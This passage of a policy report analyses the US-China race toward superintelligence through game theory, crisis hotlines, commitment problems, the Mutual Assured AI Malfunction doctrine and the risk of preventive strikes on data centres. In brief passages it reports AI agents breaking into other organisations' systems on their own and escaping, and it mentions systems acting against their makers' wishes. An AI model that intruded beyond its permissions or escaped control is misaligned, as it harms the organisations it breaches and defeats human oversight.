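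Leaders act on what they believe about attack and defence, even when those beliefs are wrong. In 1914 most European leaders expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, as Prussia had under Bismarck, so they felt strong pressure to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Navies, by contrast, expected mines and submarines to make attacking hard, so they prepared to defend, and the war at sea began without the same rush.

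Governments also misjudge how they look to others. In 1949 Dean Acheson told the Senate that NATO threatened only countries planning aggression. An official who thinks this way will treat a rival's protest as a sign of guilt. American officials who regard chip controls as purely defensive could easily misread Chinese complaints this way. But Jervis also warns of the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s thought needless fear had led to the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

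### A worked example of a message and a silence

A message, or the lack of one, can decide whether a frightened government attacks, because it can change how likely the government thinks it is to be attacked. Suppose, using invented figures, that striking first would do a government 40 units of harm and that being attacked while it waits would do 100. Waiting does no harm if no attack comes. If the chance of attack is 30%, waiting does 30 units of harm on average, so the government should wait. At 50%, the average is 50, so it should strike. The two choices are equally harmful at 40%.

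Schelling's rule compares the losses from two mistakes. Striking a peaceful rival causes an avoidable loss of 40. Failing to strike a hostile one causes an avoidable loss of 60, because the government loses 100 instead of 40. By this rule, it should strike once the chance of an attack exceeds 40 percent.

The government first puts the chance of attack at 5%. Then an AI agent from the rival's country breaks into its military network. Such intrusions precede 90% of attacks, because attackers use them to prepare, but they also happen by accident in 5% of peaceful cases. Out of 20,000 situations with a 5% chance of attack, the rival is about to attack in 1,000, and an intrusion occurs in 900 of those. The rival is innocent in the other 19,000, and an intrusion occurs in 950 of those. An attack is therefore coming in 900 of the 1,850 situations with an intrusion, or 49%. At that probability the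 government should strike, although it would hit an innocent rival more than half the time.

Now suppose the two governments have a crisis line. After an intrusion, an innocent government would use it to say that the intrusion was an accident in 90% of cases, and an attacker would say the same in 50% of cases to gain time.

| What the government knows | Rival about to attack | Rival innocent | Chance of attack | Cheaper choice |
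|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% | Wait |
| An intrusion | 900 | 950 | 49% | Strike |
| An intrusion, then a message saying "accident" | 450 | 855 | 34% | Wait |
| An intrusion, then silence on a working line | 450 | 95 | 83% | Strike |
| An intrusion, then a message, if attackers always send one | 900 | 855 | 51% | Strike |

The message still prevents a strike even though half of all attackers would send it falsely, because 90% of innocent governments would send it. After the intrusion, the odds of an attack are 18 to 19. Receiving the message multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two rates, 50/90, which gives 10 to 19, or a 34% probability. Silence multiplies the odds by five, because 50% of attackers stay silent but only 10% of innocent governments do. If attackers always sent the message, receiving it would multiply the odds by 100/90 and make an attack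 seem slightly more likely.

A channel therefore helps only if innocent governments use it more reliably than attackers do, and in this example the gap has to be wide. If innocent governments send the message 90% of the time, receiving it keeps the chance of attack under 40% only if attackers send it less than about 63% of the time. If attackers send it half the time, innocent governments must send it more than about 71% of the time to meet the same limit.

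Attackers will copy any message they can send without giving something up, so officials should prefer claims that are hard to fake, such as the shutdown time in the Chengdu example.

The hotline sorts the 1,850 alarming cases into 1,305 in which the government has a little less to fear and 545 in which it has more to fear than before, but it doesn't reduce fear on average. The government's average loss falls only from 40 to about 36, because it now sometimes waits when the rival really is attacking. Innocent rivals gain much more, because the government strikes only the 95 that fail to answer instead of all 950.

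In this example the government would strike even if it had no line, so silence only makes it more certain. A slightly calmer government might start by putting the chance of attack at 3%. The same intrusion would raise its estimate to 36%, and with no line it would wait. If it had a working line and got no answer, its estimate would rise to 74% and it would strike. An innocent government that failed to answer would then be worse off than if there had been no line.

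Silence is alarming only if people expect an answer. Beijing has left many American calls unanswered, and if innocent Chinese leaders stay silent as often as hostile ones would, Washington learns nothing from their silence and the estimate stays at 49%. A missed call is more dangerous once both sides are used to replying, because silence caused by a broken cable or an official afraid to wake the leader would then look like guilt.

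The calculation also assumes that only one government is afraid. If the innocent side's officials realise that their silence has pushed the other side's estimate past 40%, they have reason to expect an attack and may decide to strike first.

### War between governments that understand each other

Messages that prevent wars do so by supplying information, but James Fearon showed in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that some wars have a cause that information cannot remove. He began with a puzzle: war is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two evenly matched states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, which is a half chance of winning 100, minus the cost of 10. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is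 better for both than war.

Private information is one of Fearon's explanations for why states fail to reach such a deal. A state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and it can get better terms by exaggerating them. Each side therefore discounts what the other says, and one of them may demand too much. AI makes this worse because neither government can see the other's unreleased models. A government can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one, because a rival that was shown a secret way into its own networks would repair them.

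Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot bind themselves to their promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. Suppose that whoever attacked first would win 70% of the time. After subtracting 10 for the losses of war, each side could expect 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. They might agree to take 50 each, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and knows the other would too. If the attacker won only 55% of the time, attacking would be worth 45, and both would prefer to keep their 50.

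In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that look different. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. They are evenly matched today, but in a few years the declining state will have only a 20% chance of winning a war. If it fights now, it can expect 40. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 70 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state at most 30, so it does better to fight now.

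The rising state would promise to leave its rival 45 for good, because it would keep 55 instead of the 40 it can expect from a war today. But once it is stronger, nothing will make it keep the promise, and both sides know this in advance. By Powell's logic, this makes fighting now worthwhile only if the shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth 30 to the declining state and waiting could bring it as much as 40, so it could do better by waiting.

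Both sides in this example understand their situation, and better information could make war more likely by showing the declining state how fast it is losing ground. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how far this applies to AI. Sarah Kreps thinks that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. More openness would help if the problem were private information, but if the problem were a shift in power, a clear view of who was about to win would frighten the loser. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because it makes developers cut corners.

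Fearon, writing about AGI 30 years after his article, doubts that the shift would be as complete as people fear. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion. This is a strong argument against expecting a race to end in total domination. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. In 1914, Europe's leaders rushed their armies to the front because they overestimated the advantage of attacking.

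### Rushing an AI system out first

A government can also go first without attacking, by rushing to build a powerful AI system before its rival does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two identical countries. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has picked. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner's payoff is A and the loser's is B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the danger of a catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning is x, which is less than half.

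Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where x is the slower country's chance of winning, A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing. Abraham and colleagues put no numbers on their payoffs, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the expected gain is 24.

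| What the countries choose | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 54 for the faster, 6 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a shared cost of 10, which is less than the gain of 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 50, although they could have had 60 if both had held back. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

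With a shared cost of 30, the game becomes a coordination game. A country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (60 against 54) and to accelerate if its rival accelerates (30 against 6). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will (the gain of 24 divided by the cost of 30). A government could therefore want restraint, think its rival probably wanted the same, and still race.

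Jervis illustrates the same problem with hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together, though each may chase a rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), some researchers call the AI race a "trust dilemma" for this reason and think mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. Whether they are right depends on how the benefit of winning compares with the danger of hurrying, and nobody has measured either. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two governments see the benefits and dangers alike, but by Sullivan's account they did not at the Geneva talks.

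The model by Abraham and colleagues pessimistically assumes that one racing country is enough to bring about the whole shared cost, so a second racer adds no danger. That is why joining a race is always the best reply to a rival who has started one, however terrible the catastrophe would be. They list this assumption among those that others might change, and changing it can reverse the result. If a second racer doubled the shared cost from 30 to 60, a country facing a racing rival would get 0 by racing and 6 by holding back. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

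*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar assumption and reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the loser gets almost nothing, and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely because the rival will deploy AGI anyway. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on when a country deploys. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government that waits stays safe as long as its rival fears retaliation, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

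A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Either might launch an unfinished system just to keep the other from deploying first, a form of pre-emption that involves no attack.

This argument depends on the assumption that the loser has nothing left. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed country could lose the race and still be safe from invasion, it can accept some delay. Jervis recalls the same dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

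### Repeated choices and sabotage

Countries can change their pace over time. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues have the two countries invest in rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it does, both collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint can then last even where it would fail in a single round, as long as the careful pace yields higher returns in the meantime.

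Restraint gets harder to sustain the closer AGI seems, because the careful pace must then offer a larger advantage over breaking away. Take the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, and suppose that each country sticks to the pace it picks. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, the careful pace must yield only about 1.6 more per round than breaking away. At 50%, it must yield 14 more.

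The countries can also agree to hold back, under the threat that both will race permanently if either cheats. This threat is useful only if each can detect the other's cheating, which is the main reason Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so much.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gives the United States and China a more hostile option, sabotage. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but in the single-round game each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can support restraint. The disagreement is a reason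 not to assume that two governments will learn to cooperate just because they keep dealing with each other.

Root does find an opening for cooperation when he also considers dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, systems that act against their makers' wishes, and the spread of dangerous technology. The cooperation he has in mind would aim to stop that spread, which resembles the aim Bessent described in May.

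### What information can cure and what needs a promise

Information can prevent a war that would start from a mistake about the present, for example by showing that an intrusion was an accident or that a rival is stronger than a government believed. It can also stop a race in the coordination game, because a country that becomes sure its rival is holding back does best by holding back too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance has the opposite effect. A country that knows its rival is holding back can get 74 by accelerating and only 60 by keeping its word. If inspectors confirmed that a Chinese laboratory had paused, that alone would give an American one more reason to continue. Their reports would support restraint only if cheating also brought a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

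The problem is similar when surprise gives a large advantage, since each side would gain by breaking its promise the night it was made. Schelling proposed changing what the two sides are able to do. He compared them to distrustful business partners who put two padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a government might benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

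Such gestures are harder with AI, because a country cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model that finds flaws in its rival's networks.

Fear of what a rival might do in the future is the hardest to calm. Jervis writes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not develop aggressive aims later, and that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. An American president could honestly tell Xi that the United States would never use superintelligence to dominate China, and Xi could believe him and still worry about the next president.

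*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing restraint in ways others can believe. A rival may need to trust that restraint only until the strategic situation changes. In Powell's example, the declining state would have no reason to fight if it expected to catch up before the rising state could exploit its lead.

Jervis adds that two sides can break a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side then loses little if the other cheats, and can check that the other has kept its word before taking the next step. This takes time, and if AGI arrived as a sudden breakthrough, one side might gain a decisive lead before they had completed more than a few steps.

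## How likely is an attack on a rival's AI programme?

A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first could wait, race, or try to damage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would choose to damage it, and that this threat would deter any state from trying to dominate AI alone. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Analysts who have examined this idea mostly think open war over AI is unlikely, but they are less sure that quieter attacks are unlikely.

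### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear powers hold back from attacking each other because the one attacked could still destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, states hold back from aggressive bids for sole control of superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would do so because the winner might use superintelligence to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

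*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a range of responses to a rival's AI project, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, with wider war beyond that. It argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the leading AI powers are already in a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make the order of responses clear in advance, put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and see enough of each other's projects to rule out a secret bid for dominance.

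The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear power can wait until missiles are on their way before carrying out its threat. A state that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to attack first, in peacetime, based on a forecast of what a rival project will produce, and its target would probably be a private company.

Root's game-theory model is a reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. In its single-round version, both sides sabotage each other at equilibrium, so the threat deters neither of them.

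### What the threat depends on

The threat works only if each side can see a dangerous project coming. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could probably detect an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney doubts that American laboratories can keep Chinese intelligence out, and expects even a rapid burst of AI progress to take months or years. But predicting what an unprecedented system will do is much harder than spying on the people building it.

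Governments can't count AI models as they count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even for published models, estimates of how far China lags behind the United States differ by months. A government could therefore attack a project that was far from superintelligence. A quick exchange of messages might prevent that mistake, but the channel the two governments agreed in September is for incidents, and neither has said that the other could use it to ask about a training run.

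Each side also has to know which act would bring an attack. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Delaney points out that this is a matter of degree, and that the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step gave China a clear reason to act. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI companies. If so, the companies have started to cross the most likely red line, though neither government has said where it is.

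An attack must also be large enough to delay the project and small enough that the victim doesn't treat it as the start of a war. Delaney notes that the United States seems to have no way of telling a conventional strike by China's long-range missiles from a nuclear one. Cyberattacks avoid that problem, but neither government has published a doctrine on how it would treat a cyberattack that ruined a data centre, so the attacker would have to guess how much the victim would tolerate.

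The small gap between the two countries would also make it hard for American officials to believe that Beijing had attacked only to stop a dangerous project. By the December count, China's best open models trail the best public ones by about three months, so an attack that set American developers back six months could put China in front if Chinese developers kept working. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China agreed to one too, but that would take a negotiated agreement that each side could check, which the two governments don't have.

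### Objections and replies

Delaney restates the argument as three claims, each dependent on the ones before it, and gives them rough probabilities. The claims assume that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, but the logic applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have even more reason to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means.

| Claim | Delaney's odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
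|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | China's nuclear weapons would probably still work as a deterrent |
| China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months or more | About 60% | China could not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up anyway |
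| The United States will then back down | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or keep building in protected sites |

Multiplying the odds gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The same odds imply a 42% chance that China carries out sabotage on that scale, and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States continues anyway. These are one analyst's guesses, and they assume that the United States is heading for superintelligence alone. The 42% includes cyberattacks, so most of it may not involve missiles or deaths.

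Many critics objected to the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Delaney reports that Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, replied that the comparison was always loose and that the argument stands without it. That answers complaints about the name, but someone would still have to attack first on the basis of a forecast.

Delaney describes two answers to the objection about missing red lines. One is that uncertainty can also deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before they shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. But a Russian pilot knows where the border is, and NATO can watch him cross it. With AI, it is also unclear where the line is, whether anyone has crossed it and whether the other side has noticed.

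The other answer is that an attacker can communicate its red lines by escalating gradually. China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation before anything worse. This could work if the sabotage were open, but a covert attack is meant to look like a fault or hide who did it, so the victim may learn nothing about the attacker's red lines. After the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems by themselves, a government could also make the reverse mistake and take an escaped agent for the start of a sabotage campaign.

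Delaney also considers the objection that missile strikes on civilian AI projects, unlike cyberattacks, are far outside normal state behaviour. Delaney replies that strategic ideas can change fast, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

People who agree on how likely MAIM is can still disagree on whether it is desirable. Delaney suggests that this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much better or worse a US-dominated future would be than one shared with China. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get that pause. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also fears that great powers might launch a preventive war, but he prefers to rely on mutual restraint,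 assurance and resilience.

### When leaders would be most tempted

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most systematic study of the temptation to attack a rival's AI programme. It covers attacks meant to stop a rival from getting AGI and attacks meant to keep a monopoly on it. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an issue of a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables in the paper's framework.

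**The expected shift in power.** Leaders are most tempted to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting benefit from being first. They are much less tempted if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because the trailing state then has time to catch up. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) gives some support to the slower picture, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by finding valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this might not always work.

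**Whether an attack would work.** Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to consider force if it seems a cost-effective way to prevent decline. Experts disagree on whether it would be. Delaney says that computing power is so concentrated that sabotage would be fairly easy. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the American AI industry is already hard to cripple because of its size and variety. Both could be right about different goals, since an attacker might delay one company's largest training run and still leave several rivals working on the same thing.

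An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme could, at worst, lead to nuclear war. Spreading computing power among more sites, or protecting those sites better, would make an attack harder to carry out.

**Whether conflict looks inevitable.** A leader who expects war anyway, or expects the rival to make ruthless demands once it is stronger, has less to lose by fighting now. Expectations probably favour peace for now, since the two presidents met three times in 2026 and have extended their trade truce. A crisis over Taiwan could change that within days.

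Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely. One plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and might use it to make an attack easier and more effective, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over something it had not yet seen.

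If Burdette and Demelash are right, an attack by whichever country gets AGI first, to keep the other from catching up, is a greater danger than an attack by the country that is behind. The United States is more likely to get there first, given its lead. Discussion of MAIM usually assumes that China would attack because it was behind.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find a related problem in the case for racing. Americans who favour a race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, the losing side has a strong reason to go to war before the race ends. Americans who accept them should therefore expect an attack before the United States reaches superintelligence.

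The likelihood of an attack depends on what leaders believe about AI, which makes it awkward to advise them. Clark describes a trap for AI policy experts, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely. Mueller advises governments that lead the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, need China to believe in the danger, since it can't be expected to threaten an attack otherwise.

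### Nuclear weapons and deniable attacks

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that a preventive war over AI is unlikely. In the same volume as Mueller, James Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side wins. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet American superiority hasn't made it safe to invade or persuaded its leaders to give up their nuclear weapons.

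Fearon thinks AGI would not change this, so he sees too little danger in a rival's breakthrough to justify a pre-emptive attack. But the auction can also raise the risk. A government that believed its survival was at stake would bid high, and a limited attack on a data centre might then turn into a nuclear crisis. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union improve its position. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

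Fearon also suggests that AI-assisted hacking might discourage attacks. A commander who doesn't know whether an enemy has hacked his systems is less confident that a complicated operation will go to plan. If both sides had the same doubts, Fearon writes, this could be "a mild force for peace". The benefit would disappear if one side could clear the other's hackers out of its systems while keeping its own hackers inside the other's.

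Mueller argues that an attack would happen only if AI gave leaders a reason to strike and deterrence then failed. He thinks deterrence between great powers is strongest against large attacks, because everyone can see who launched them and the consequences are obvious. Small attacks are harder to deter. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, and retaliation in kind may not discourage a state that trails in AI, since it would gladly lose its own weaker industry if its rival lost a stronger one. But the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage, and a small conflict can grow into a large one.

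Mueller also argues that the historical evidence is strongly against accidental wars, and that leaders start wars by deciding to. If he is right, an escaped AI agent couldn't start a war alone, but it could affect a leader's decision by changing what they believe about a rival's plans.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked several rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon. Many historians think the 1981 attack led Saddam Hussein to put more people and money into a secret programme, which suggests that a strike can delay one project and speed up another.

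Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet and American deliberations in the 1960s about attacking China's nuclear weapons programme as precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It is good evidence that a state can sabotage a strategic programme without starting a war, but weaker evidence that sabotage stops such programmes, since Iran replaced the machines within months.

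The Chinese case resembles the present one more closely. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether Soviet leaders would join or accept action against China's nuclear programme, and they showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though it saw a hostile government approaching a decisive weapon, had far greater military strength and had little to fear from Chinese retaliation.

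Five years later the Soviet Union faced a similar choice. After border fighting with China in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had a few nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not strike.

Past cases suggest that states attack programmes whose owners can't retaliate severely, and hesitate when the target is large or nuclear-armed. But there are few cases, and the same restraint might not apply to a technology that some leaders expect to be more important than nuclear weapons. A trained AI model is also easier to preserve than a reactor, because its owner can store copies elsewhere.

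### Data centres as military targets

Data centres became military targets during the Iran war of 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran responded with missile and drone strikes, and in March it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to analysts, both sides had attacked data centres. Early in the war, a strike hit a data centre that reportedly handled most payments to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards also reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, a large AI data centre in the Emirates, if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid.

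In *Data Center Warfare*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value strategic targets. Developers may train one model on more than 100,000 chips, and a single training run could soon need a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Vogt and Kollars also expect new clusters of data centres to affect military planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

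Iran's attacks weaken the argument that nobody would treat a commercial data centre as a target. They are weaker evidence that a country would launch a preventive attack on an AI programme, because Iran was already at war, was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and hit buildings in the Gulf rather than in the United States. The closest parallel for China might be a data centre in Malaysia where a Chinese company rents chips. Although Malaysia would disagree, an attacker could regard a strike there as less provocative than one in China.

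Strikes on American or Chinese data centres are more likely to happen during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry in such a war, to weaken its economy and armed forces or to pressure its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

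Some Americans want Washington to plan for peacetime strikes too. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the CNAS report. Its summary recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which they must decide when and how to keep China from building AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes's options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. He would consider strikes even before China had finished building it. At an online event in early September, he urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

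Stokes is asking officials to study the option in case a surprise Chinese breakthrough wipes out the American lead, and he acknowledges that strikes could lead to general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

An attack would be hard to time. American officials would be risking nuclear war over a forecast if they attacked before China had AGI. Afterwards they would have better evidence, but Chinese developers could already have copied the model to sites the Americans didn't know about.

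There is no sign that the US government has adopted the idea, but Beijing can't easily check that. A Chinese planner who read the proposal might reasonably move AI work into secret or protected sites. That would make Chinese progress harder for Americans to see, and MAIM depends partly on their being able to see it. Stokes also recommends that the United States talk to China about AGI and include it in any diplomatic channel on AI.

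### Do China's leaders think they are in a race?

Much of the alarm in Washington is based on the assumption that China is racing towards superintelligence. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race".

Critics think Americans largely created this idea of a race. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces how people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to focus on China in 2021 and 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology leaders, investors and foundations seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Accounts of how the idea spread don't show that it is false, so China's actions are better evidence.

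In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl argues that the two countries are not on the same path to AI leadership. The Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 supports his argument, since it sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, not for building AGI. According to Jake Sullivan, the Chinese officials who went to Geneva in 2024 treated the loss of control over superintelligence as an abstract worry. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

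Stokes looked at Chinese policy in four ways and found a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He concludes that AGI is rising up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

There is some evidence from Chinese companies that China is racing to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Chinese laboratories are only months behind the American ones. But a country that only wanted useful AI would also try to build strong models, so the small gap doesn't show what the government is aiming for. Still, nearly all the judgements that China isn't racing come from Western analysts working from public documents, and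 Chinese leaders who were secretly racing would have good reason to deny it.

Chinese leaders probably want leading AI but don't yet believe that the first country to build superintelligence will control the world. That makes a Chinese attack less likely. Delaney puts the chance of serious Chinese sabotage at 42%, assuming a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power. If that chance were 30% and Delaney's other odds stayed the same, the chance of sabotage would be 18%.

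Mueller offers another reason for China to leave American laboratories alone. Beijing may be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy what they learn and use it better than they do. Sabotage would then destroy something China hoped to use. Beijing may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. American measures against distillation and espionage, and limits on chip exports, are meant to make copying harder, so if they succeed they will also weaken China's reason not to attack.

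American leaders' beliefs about China may matter more than China's actual aims. If they wrongly believe that China is racing to build advanced AI, they could rush their own development or consider a strike against a Chinese project with more modest aims. Chinese leaders might then start racing in response, which would seem to confirm the Americans' original belief.

Beijing's view of superintelligence could also change quickly. Many Chinese engineers were alarmed when Anthropic unveiled Mythos in the spring of 2026, and both governments began discussing an emergency channel soon afterwards. If Chinese leaders dismissed superintelligence until an American company was close to building it, they would have little time to check the evidence and few options for stopping it.

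## What can reduce the danger when neither side trusts the other?

A government that discovered late that its rival was close to superintelligence would have more choices if both countries had already taken some precautions. Either country can take several of these on its own. Others need an agreement, but only one where each side would see for itself if the other broke it. Limits on what companies may build are the hardest to agree on, because a rival sees little of what happens inside a laboratory.

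### Limits a government sets for itself

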